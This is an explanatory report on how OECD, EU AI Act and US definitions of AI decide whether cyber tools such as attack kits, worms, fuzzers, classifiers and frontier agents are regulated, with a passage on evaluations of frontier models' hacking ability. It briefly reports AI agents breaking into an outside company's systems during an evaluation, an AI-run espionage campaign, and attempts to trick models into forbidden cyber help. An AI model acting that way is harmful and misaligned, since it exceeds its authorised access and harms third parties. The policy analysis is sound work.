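# How legal definitions of AI decide which cyber tools fall under AI rules

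## What does a legal definition of AI do, and which cyber tools must it sort?

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which software a statute, regulation or government order treats as AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one, and US federal law contains an older one with different wording. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, maintains a model definition that the EU drew on. Software for attacking and defending computers is hard to classify under all of them. Some of it runs on scripts written by hand twenty years ago, some uses rules learned from data, and the newest kind uses large language models that can plan and carry out a break-in. If a tool meets a definition, its maker may have to assess its risks or apply for a licence before exporting it.

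### The definition as a gate

The scope of a rule is the range of cases it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) splits scope into four parts: what the rule covers, whom it covers, where it applies and from when. A definition of AI settles the "what". In practice, the tool's maker, or a regulator or judge if there is a dispute, compares the tool with the definition, and the law's duties apply only if the tool matches. They consider how much harm the tool can do only after that comparison. A law that covers only AI therefore doesn't apply to a program that wipes a hospital's records by following fixed rules, however much harm it does.

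A legal definition of AI can leave out a dangerous tool that lawmakers wanted to regulate, which is a gap, or cover a harmless one, which is overreach. Schuett calls such definitions under-inclusive and over-inclusive and ties each problem to a legal principle. A gap makes the law less effective, while overreach violates proportionality, since the EU's treaties forbid the Union to do more than its aims require. One example of a gap in Schuett's paper is a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A definition that covers only machines that achieve their goals would exclude this car, although its failure is the reason to regulate it. The paper's example of overreach is game-playing software.

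What counts as either error depends on the law's purpose. Leaving out a computer worm does not weaken a law against biased hiring software, but it creates a gap in a law meant to keep attack software away from hostile states.

Drafters have found it hard to write a definition that is neither too broad nor too narrow. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, covered software built with any technique on an annexed list. A critique from the same year by Germany's Deggendorf Institute of Technology, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that this wording would turn almost all existing and future software into "AI". Part of the difficulty is that, as the OECD concedes in *What is AI?*, there is no clear line between AI and other software, only a continuum of features. The OECD gives the example of programs that read printed text, which most people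 once thought of as AI and no longer do, though they use textbook AI methods. A law must still classify each tool as AI or not, so wherever drafters put the line, some tools on either side of it will be much alike.

Schuett rated the definitions then in circulation against six requirements for good legal wording. By his ratings, which he admits are subjective, the definitions failed three requirements because they covered too much, left gaps and were imprecise. It was debatable whether lay people could understand them and whether officials could apply them, and they clearly met only the requirement of flexibility. The ratings predate the OECD's 2023 revision and the final text of the AI Act, so they are more useful as a list of things to check in the current wording than as a judgement of it.

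### Five kinds of gate

Governments have used five kinds of gate for software and AI models:

- Technique: the tool passes if it works in a certain way, for instance by inferring from its input how to produce an output.
- Training compute: a model passes if its developer used more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it.
- Measured capability: a model passes if it does well enough on tests of what it can do.
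- A list of items: a product passes if it fits a description on an official list, as with export controls on sensitive goods.
- A named product: a product passes because an official has named it.

An official needs different knowledge to apply each of them. The developer's training records are enough for a compute gate, but a count of operations doesn't directly measure hacking ability. Testing a model's abilities gets closer to the harm, but somebody has to run the tests and decide what score matters. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, using a classified benchmark, and made participation voluntary for developers. A company therefore cannot work out alone whether its model is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that reaches that score. An item list need not mention AI.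 Naming a product leaves no doubt about that product but covers nothing else. For example, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models.

Lawmakers can also apply several tests in sequence. The OECD deliberately made its definition broad enough to cover systems from simple to complex, and it expects governments to add criteria that narrow it for a particular use. Similarly, under the AI Act, a system that counts as AI must meet further criteria before the heavier duties apply.

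### Six sample tools

Six tools, lettered A to F, cover the range from plain scripts to the largest models.

Tool A is a scripted attack kit. The standard example is Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003 and the security company Rapid7 now maintains. Its contributors write a separate module for each known flaw. The user picks a module, chooses a target machine and decides what should happen if the break-in works, and the software then runs the steps the module's authors wrote. Security testers use it on the networks of companies that hire them, students learn on it, and criminals use it too.

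Tool B is a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next without a person starting each copy. It follows fixed rules and does not learn. It picks addresses, tries the flaws its author programmed it to exploit, installs a copy of itself and carries on, and the copy does the same. Worms of this kind do harm by multiplying, and a few have done a great deal. Criminals and states release worms, but defenders seldom do. One exception was Welchia, released in 2003, which removed another worm, Blaster, from infected machines and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but clogged networks in the process.

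Tool C searches for bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records the ones that crash it. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. A symbolic solver treats the input as an algebraic unknown, collects the conditions that lead to a given point in the program and computes an input that meets them. Mayhem, from the Carnegie Mellon spin-off ForAllSecure, combined the two methods and won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven machines found, repaired and exploited flaws without human help. Neither method has to learn from examples, but both produce inputs that no programmer thought of, so the bug finder is the hard case for any legal test based on technique. Software companies use these tools to check their own code before release, and attackers use them on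 other people's code.

Tool D is a trained classifier. Engineers collect, say, a million files that analysts have labelled malicious or harmless, and a learning algorithm adjusts a formula until it separates the two groups. The formula then scores new files. Many spam filters do the same with email. Anomaly detectors usually learn what ordinary network traffic looks like without using labels, and flag departures from it. Malware authors also use classifiers to test whether a new program will evade detection before they release it.

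Tool E is a small open-weight language model tuned for security work. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Tuning is further training on specialist material such as vulnerability reports. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, from 2025, has eight billion parameters, few enough for a single workstation, and a security team can use a model like it to summarise alerts without sending data outside the organisation. In 2023, a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, reportedly a tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests AI models, explains that a developer that has published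 a model can no longer monitor its users, ban them or withdraw it, and that anyone with the parameters can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

Tool F is a frontier model working as an agent. US intelligence community guidance, cited in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance. Under that description, a model can leave the category when better ones appear, even if its own abilities haven't changed. To make an agent, engineers connect the model to other software. The model receives a goal and proposes a command, the surrounding program runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one, sometimes for many hours. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) for measuring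 the whole assembly of model, surrounding program, tools and autonomy, because tests of the model alone understate the risk. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and so has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but its point is sound, because a definition that covers only the model leaves out part of what makes an agent dangerous. Software developers, security teams, criminals and governments all use agents.

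### What frontier models can do as of December 2026

The abilities of tools A to D change when people write new code or supply new data, while those of frontier models have changed within months. In spring 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking exercises, according to AISI's account in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

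AISI also has a set of shorter exercises, each labelled with the time a human expert would need. Its staff timed real experts on over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest, which could be too high or too low. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the resulting trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task leading models complete reliably (four times in five) was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

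The latest result, from 1 December 2026, is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in The Last Ones, had planted no route in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The five hours in the title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The Astra models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen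 before in these tests.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that limit what can be concluded from these runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly that of an intruder who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence about moving through a hardened network, weaker evidence about getting into one from outside, and no evidence about escaping detection. AISI still regards the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

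OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it placed GPT-6 Astra in "Critical", the top tier of its risk framework. A model reaches that tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. AISI's result is independent evidence that Astra meets the second condition. OpenAI released the model widely two days later, with the restrictions described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

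Restrictions of that kind do not bind open-weight models. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A long attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's. AISI warned that its findings do not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are also much larger than tool E, so the findings are better evidence of where open models are heading than of what a small tuned one can do today.

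### Attackers and defenders use the same tools

The network owner's permission separates a security test with Metasploit from a break-in with it, and nobody can find that permission by examining the software. Examining a bug finder doesn't show how it will be used either, because its list of flaws is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to break in. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* reports that Mythos Preview helped to identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, but does not give their severity. On the market for attack software, a working exploit for an unknown browser flaw can sell for between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million.

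Governments are involved in both cyber attack and cyber defence with AI. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* covers a British government pilot that used frontier models defensively, and concludes that the models could expose attack paths that older automated tools may miss, provided that experts check the findings. Booz Allen cites a large espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, where AI did almost all of the work. The US order of June 2026 reflects both uses. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to pass the threshold, and it tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to those models where appropriate.

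A legal test based on ability cannot separate the two uses either. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that both products are the same underlying model, so any test of that model gives the same result for both. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic attributes most of the risk to direct access, and far less to a service that gives its users only a finished repair or a security alert.

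Sometimes AI agents cause harm even though no one deployed them for a hostile purpose. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym.

The developers do try to judge the purpose of each request, largely with classifiers, so tool D screens the use of tool F. These checks make both kinds of error that a legal definition makes, missing some harmful uses and catching some harmless ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, leaving the rest to other safeguards, and the company warned customers that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions of Fable and Mythos contains a similar admission about harmless requests. These companies can read the request, the surrounding conversation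 and the account's history, while an official applying a definition of AI can examine only the tool.

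## When is a security tool an AI system under the OECD and EU wording?

Whether a security tool is an AI system under the OECD or EU definition depends on how the tool arrives at its outputs. Neither definition mentions hacking, security or harm. Both depend on the verb "infers", and most of the dispute about them is over what a program has to do to infer something.

### The OECD definition of 2019 and its revision

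The OECD's member countries began work in 2018 and decided to define an "AI system" instead of AI itself, because a concrete object is more useful to policymakers than a field of research. The 2019 definition covered any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, as long as people had set its objectives. This is broad enough to include a vulnerability scanner that lists the holes in a network and advises which to patch first, even if it runs entirely on fixed rules, because it makes recommendations towards an objective that people chose.

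In November 2023 the countries approved a revision, which the OECD (2024) explained in a memorandum of 5 March 2024. A system must now be one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", rather than simply one that makes outputs. The countries also dropped the condition that people define the objectives, since some objectives are only implicit. For example, engineers who train a language model to imitate human writing may not know what objectives it has picked up from the text. The countries made two smaller changes, adding "content" to the list of outputs, which suits programs that write text or code, and noting that systems differ in how far they adapt after release. US federal law still uses wording derived from the 2019 text.

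Inference in machine learning usually means using a finished model to turn a new input into an output. The memorandum also applies the word to building the system, when developers or algorithms derive a model from data or other input. According to the OECD, that other input can be knowledge, rules and code written by people, so its definition of AI includes systems that never learned from examples. One of its illustrations is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, which are enough to make legal moves, but it found good moves largely by reasoning about how a game might continue. Another illustration is driving software with a rule to stop at a red light, which the OECD treats as an AI system whose objectives are implicit in its rules.

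### Article 3(1) of the AI Act

The EU took over most of the revised wording in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 February 2025. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Commission breaks the definition into seven elements. Only one of them separates the six sample tools:

| Element | Effect on the six tools |
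|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | All pass |
| Some autonomy by design | All pass, because each produces results that nobody controls by hand |
| Possible adaptiveness after release | Optional, so no tool can fail |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | All pass |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Decides the matter |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | All pass; a worm decides which address to try next |
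| Outputs able to influence a physical or virtual environment | All pass, the worm and the attack kit most obviously |

Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, came to a similar view after applying the definition's elements to a questionnaire that estimates a person's risk of rheumatic disease. Four of the elements would fit a spell checker, a tax calculator or an appointment scheduler just as well, even if people had written all the rules.

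The autonomy condition is easy to meet. The Commission excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. A program that waits for someone to type in data and then produces a result by itself is autonomous enough, so Metasploit meets the condition. Villalobos-Quesada finds the condition unclear, since practically every computer program does something automatically, and she could not settle whether her questionnaire met it. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin (2026) concludes that autonomy cannot distinguish AI from other software if the word means no more than automation. The Commission's reading requires no more than automation, so the condition does not separate AI from other software.

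Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use. Under the Act, an AI system "may" have it but doesn't have to, so a malware classifier can be an AI system even if its maker stopped training it before release.

The remaining element is inference. Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble that explains the definition, gives the word two senses: the process of obtaining outputs, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. It lists two groups of techniques that make inference possible, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from "encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task". It also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The law-firm blog Data Protection Report sees a contradiction here, because people also write the rules of an expert system,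 a program that applies specialists' knowledge to new cases, and the recital's wording on encoded knowledge appears to include expert systems. The OECD text has no such exclusion, so the status of purely rule-based software is less settled there than in the EU.

### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Commission approved its guidelines in February 2025 but had still not formally adopted them in April, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted. It formally adopted them on 29 July 2025 as C(2025) 5053. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and rules out a complete list of AI systems.

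Companies and national authorities have to work with the reading in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, refer readers back to the 2025 text and repeat that some software, including some automated decision-making software, falls outside the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the simplification law of July 2026, also left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged, though it rewrote the term "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions of smaller companies.

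The Commission's guidelines give examples of both groups of techniques. The machine learning examples include learning from labelled data, as in spam detection; learning from unlabelled data, as in anomaly detection; language models; and reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error in response to a reward. The logic- and knowledge-based examples include expert systems, deductive engines, symbolic reasoning, and "search and optimisation methods".

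The Commission then describes four kinds of software that may infer "in a narrow manner" and still fall outside the definition, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output:

- Mathematical optimisation: software that speeds up or approximates established methods, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation.
- Basic data processing: software that follows fixed instructions and never learns, reasons or models, such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet.
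- Classical heuristics: software that uses rules of thumb or trial and error where an exact solution is impractical, such as a chess program using minimax, a method that looks ahead through possible moves and assumes that the opponent will reply as well as possible.
- Simple prediction: software whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, such as a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

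### One spam filter, two legal answers

A very small spam filter shows what the inference test measures. The filter looks for two features in a message. A link to an unknown website adds 1.2 to the score and the word "invoice" adds 0.8. The filter then subtracts 1.5, because most mail is harmless, and a standard formula called the logistic function converts the total into a probability. For a message with both features:

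p = 1/(1 + e^−(1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5)) = 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62

The filter blocks any message that scores above 0.5, so it blocks this one. A message with only the link scores 0.43, one with only the word scores 0.33, and one with neither scores 0.18. The filter therefore behaves like a single rule that blocks a message only if it has both.

Suppose a learning algorithm set the three numbers by adjusting them until the scores agreed with the labels on 100,000 old emails. This is supervised learning, which the Commission illustrates with a trained spam detector in paragraph 33 of the guidelines, so the filter looks like an AI system. If an analyst instead typed in the same three numbers from experience, recital 12 excludes the filter because a person defined all the rules. Both versions give every message the same score, so the official cannot tell them apart by testing the finished program and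 needs the development records.

Real tools often mix human and learned choices. Poretschkin sorts these mixtures into five levels. At level 0, people fix everything, as the analyst did. At level 1, people choose a formula and data determine its numbers, as in the learned version of the filter. At level 2, data also select among options that people have listed, such as which features to use. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, as when an algorithm grows a tree of yes-or-no questions. At level 4, which includes neural networks and language models, data also shape how the system represents its input.

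The study compares two credit scorecards in an experiment with 150,000 loan records. Algorithms picked the variables and cut-off points for one, and researchers picked them by hand for the other. Both scorecards ended up with the same kind of logistic formula as the spam filter. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.852 and 0.850. For one variable, the number of payments that were one to two months late, both methods produced effectively the same cut-offs. The automated scorecard belongs to level 3 and the manual one to level 1, so a legal threshold set between those levels would regulate a lender using one and exempt a lender using the other, even though the scorecards perform almost equally well.

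A developer could also try to exploit the difference by training a filter, reading off the weights and typing them into a rule engine as if a person had chosen them. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, warn of this kind of regulatory arbitrage, particularly where rule-based software contains results from statistics or machine learning. One of their cases is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Under the Act, copied weights should still count as learned, because Recital 12 excludes only rules that people "solely" defined, and the Commission looks at the building phase as well as the finished product. But the copying would be hard to prove, since the weights themselves don't show where they came from.

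### Where the guidelines conflict with themselves

The learned filter is a logistic regression, meaning a model of this form fitted to data. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". On one reading, regression is therefore not AI. The spam detector in paragraph 33 would then be an AI system if its maker used a neural network, but perhaps not if its maker used the formula above, although the Commission's description fits both.

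Two other readings avoid the clash. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude software that speeds up the calculation of a regression, not the regression itself. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, reaches the same result from paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes improving a system's computing performance from adjusting its model for making decisions. A regression that decides who gets a public benefit belongs to the second kind, so ICCL regards it as AI. Poretschkin leaves open whether the threshold lies at level 1 or above it. It lies above level 1 if paragraph 42 excludes regression, and at level 1 if fitting numbers to data already counts as deriving a model.

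ICCL's reading fits the Act better. Under Recital 12, learning, reasoning or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing, and fitting weights to labelled emails is learning by any ordinary standard. But the Commission's sentence is badly written, and lenders have a reason to prefer the broader exclusion. Data Protection Report expects financial services firms to welcome it because they use regression for credit scoring and insurance.

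ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasoning. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but paragraph 42 describes systems that have this capacity and don't go beyond such processing. The Commission also treats a technique's long use as a sign that it is basic, which ICCL calls irrelevant, and paragraph 49 excludes some machine learning because of its modest performance. ICCL published these objections on 7 February 2025, and the July version still contains every sentence ICCL criticised.

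The guidelines' treatment of search software is harder to defend. In paragraph 39 the Commission counts search methods and expert systems as AI techniques, but in paragraph 48 it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, which is a search method. Its reason is that the program needs no prior learning from data. Expert systems don't need it either, and the Commission's own example of one is an early medical diagnosis program built from doctors' knowledge. The exclusion also fits poorly with the OECD's account of Deep Blue as an AI system that played well because it searched ahead. Under Recital 12, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. I can find no reading of paragraph 48 that reconciles it with both texts.

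The law firm Linklaters partly defends the guidelines. Its *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* agrees with the OECD that no bright line exists, and notes that other areas of law also have grey zones, such as the line in copyright between an idea and its expression. The firm's *AI know it when AI see it* adds that the guidelines at least reassure businesses that many traditional systems are outside the definition. Both points are fair answers to the charge of vagueness, but they don't help with the chess program, which falls on both sides of the line.

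### What the courts have been asked

Two Bulgarian cases at the Court of Justice could produce the first binding reading of the definition. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one, in which a telecoms company claimed unpaid bills from a customer. The customer replied that the company calculated its fees automatically and owed him an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to one for certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The Sofia District Court's 17 questions to the Court of Justice are listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). None is directly about what an AI system is, and several mention artificial intelligence alongside other automated systems. Software that multiplies minutes by a tariff would be basic data processing under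 the guidelines.

The other case, a dispute between two insurers, concerns an expert's report. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the same Sofia court asks whether the Act's high-risk category can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The "or" matters for security tools because, if the judges accepted automated outcomes as sufficient, attack kits and worms would also be AI systems. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, doubts that either case can succeed under Article 86 yet, and the Court could decide both without ruling on the definition.

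### The six tools under the EU test

Until a court rules, the text of the Act and the guidelines give these answers:

| Tool | AI system in the EU? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Scripted attack kit | No | A component that learns from past break-ins which module to try |
| B. Worm | No | A trained model that picks targets or writes new code |
| C. Bug finder | Solver: probably yes. Simple fuzzer: no. Fuzzer guided by code coverage: unsettled, probably no | A court ruling on search methods |
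| D. Trained classifier | Yes | Rules written by hand, or a method no better than an average |
| E. Small open-weight language model | Yes, once it runs inside a program | Publication of the parameters alone |
| F. Frontier model as an agent | Yes | Nothing realistic |

The attack kit does not qualify as an AI system because its contributors wrote down each step of each break-in. Some kits also compare the target's software version with a list and choose a suitable module. This is much closer to the Commission's example of a database filter than to a medical diagnosis, though a lawyer could object that the Commission mentions "matching" among the operations with which expert systems reason.

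The worm is more autonomous than anything else in the set, except perhaps the agent, because it runs for months without its author. That autonomy doesn't bring it under the EU definition, because every copy only follows the author's rules. The answer is less certain under the OECD definition, which accepts systems whose rules come from people, although a worm does little that resembles Deep Blue's reasoning.

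Among the older tools, classifiers are the easiest to identify as AI systems. The Commission names spam filters, fraud detection and anomaly detection as machine learning. Some products sold under those names would still fall outside the definition. Antivirus software that only compares files with a list of known fingerprints does not use machine learning. A network monitor that raises an alarm when daily traffic reaches three times last month's average, say 600 gigabytes against a usual 200, would also fall outside, because it is a simple prediction system in the Commission's sense even though it takes its baseline from data. The whole argument about paragraph 42 also applies to a malware classifier built on logistic regression.

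The small language model and the frontier agent both learned their abilities from data, at Poretschkin's level 4, and the Commission lists language models by name. But it is unclear whether the small model, as a file of parameters, is a system. According to guidance quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the Act does not define "AI model", and people often use the term as a synonym for "AI system". Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer who posts Foundation-Sec-8B's parameters for download has therefore published a model, and a security team that connects them to its alert queue has an AI system. The frontier agent is clearly a system because it combines a model with a program that runs its commands. The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately and does not use the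 definition of an AI system to classify them.

### The bug finder

Bug finders combine methods that fall within the AI definitions with methods that fall outside them. A simple fuzzer, which only varies its inputs at random, follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling, so it is basic data processing.

A symbolic solver works differently. For example, a program might read a number x, continue only if x is greater than 10, and crash if 3x + 7 equals 52. The solver translates the program's instructions into those two conditions and works out that x = 15, a number that appears in neither the program nor the solver. A fuzzer trying random 32-bit numbers would need about four billion attempts on average to hit it. The solver fits recital 12 almost word for word, because its engineers have encoded what each machine instruction does and the two conditions are a symbolic representation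 of the task. It also fits the deductive engines and symbolic reasoning of paragraph 39.

A solver is probably an AI system under the Act, because the three arguments a vendor could make for excluding it would also exclude medical expert systems, which the Commission expressly includes. The vendor could argue that people wrote the whole solving algorithm. People also wrote the whole of the medical expert system, and in both cases the human rules cover how to reason while the machine reaches the conclusion. The vendor could also cite paragraph 29, where the Commission ties the phrase "infers how to" to the building phase, and argue that a solver reasons only when someone uses it. The same is largely true of expert systems, and the Commission accepts elsewhere that an element need not be present in both phases. Finally, the vendor could argue that researchers described symbolic execution, the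 technique behind these solvers, in the 1970s, and that long use can indicate basic data processing. Medical expert systems date from the same decade.

A fuzzer that uses code coverage to see which inputs reach new code is the closest call. The Commission describes trial and error both as how reinforcement learning works, with a reward as feedback (paragraph 37), and as a mark of classical heuristics, which it excludes (paragraph 48). Reaching new code is a sort of reward, and the fuzzer changes what it produces in response to what it finds, a capacity the Commission finds lacking in the software it excludes. But the fuzzer derives no model. After a week's run it has a folder of useful files and a record of the code they reached, and it still applies the rule its engineers gave it. Since recital 12 refers to deriving models or algorithms, the case for leaving the fuzzer out of the definition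 is somewhat stronger.

Adding machine learning to a fuzzer might not make it an AI system. Developers can train a small model to predict which file is worth varying next, so that the fuzzer finds the same crashes sooner. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes learned "search strategies" that make optimisation software more efficient. If fuzzing counts as optimisation, the improved fuzzer is excluded, while the solver is covered even though it uses no machine learning. But under recital 12 of the Act, a component that learns from data how to achieve an objective is machine learning, so the fuzzer is covered. The recital carries more weight because it is part of the Act and the guidelines are not binding.

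Neither the Act nor the guidelines contain a rule for combinations such as Mayhem, which has both a fuzzer and a solver. Poretschkin rates a whole system at the level of its highest-level component, though the five levels apply only to systems that learn, so a solver has no level. Data Protection Report similarly doubts that an excluded optimisation method stays excluded once a developer combines it with other techniques. If one component determines how the whole is classified, Mayhem is an AI system because of its solver, and a rival that uses only a simple fuzzer is not, even if both give users the same list of flaws.

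A vendor in this position cannot get a firm answer from the Commission. Villalobos-Quesada mentions a Dutch organisation's advice to err on the side of caution, and worries that firms will take on needless work for simple tools. Data Protection Report suggests first checking whether the Act regulates how customers will use the tool, and turning to the definition only if it does. This saves most security vendors effort, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to carry no duties under the Act.

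## What duties follow in the EU when a cyber tool counts as an AI system?

Most cyber tools that count as AI systems in the EU carry only one light duty. Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate the system. Providers develop a system and sell it or put it to use under their own name, while deployers use it in their work. A company that runs a trained spam filter is a deployer, so the duty covers almost every business with email. The EU weakened the duty in July 2026 through a simplification law called the Digital Omnibus. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. Most AI systems therefore still carry a duty, although the European Commission expected them to have none.

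The heavier duties depend on the use that the provider intends. Once a tool has passed the inference test, its technique hardly matters.

### The tiers

| Tier | What puts a system there | Cyber tools in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited (Article 5) | A practice on a short list | Staff monitoring that reads mood from typing rhythm; arguably some automated scams |
| High-risk (Article 6) | A safety role in certain regulated products, or a use listed in Annex III | Some tools that score employees; controls that keep a water or power plant physically safe |
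| Transparency (Article 50) | Conversing with people, or generating text, images, audio or video | Support chatbots, decoys that chat with intruders, language models that write reports |
| None of these | Everything else | Most malware classifiers, spam filters, anomaly detectors and bug solvers |

Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't mention hacking, and its closest provision bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's decisions and cause significant harm. A program that phones employees using a clone of their manager's voice to get their passwords would arguably qualify. Malware that deceives only other software would not, because the ban protects human decisions.

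Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, with specific uses under each. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses. Article 7 limits additions to the existing eight areas, so attack tools could not become a category of their own without a change in the law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight and assess conformity before sale, according to Dastra, which sells compliance software. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, supervise and monitor the system, and keep logs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices.

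The transparency rules in Article 50 can be awkward for security firms. A honeypot is a fake system that defenders set up to attract and study intruders. If a language model poses as an employee in a honeypot and chats with a human intruder, Article 50 on its face requires the provider to let the intruder know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The exception for systems "authorised by law" to detect or prevent crime may not help a private company if no specific law authorises its decoy. Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, which could apply to a model that drafts incident reports. A vendor whose tool only summarises alerts might rely on the exception for systems that don't substantially alter the user's input.

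General-purpose products can fall into the high-risk tier for reasons unrelated to security. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission determines a product's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, terms of service and technical documents. If these present the product as suitable for everything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission counts those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. A frontier agent sold for all office work could therefore be high-risk because customers can use it to rank job applicants. Its ability to break into a hardened network has no effect on its tier, and the Act deals with that ability only through its separate duties on general-purpose models.

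### Cybersecurity in critical infrastructure

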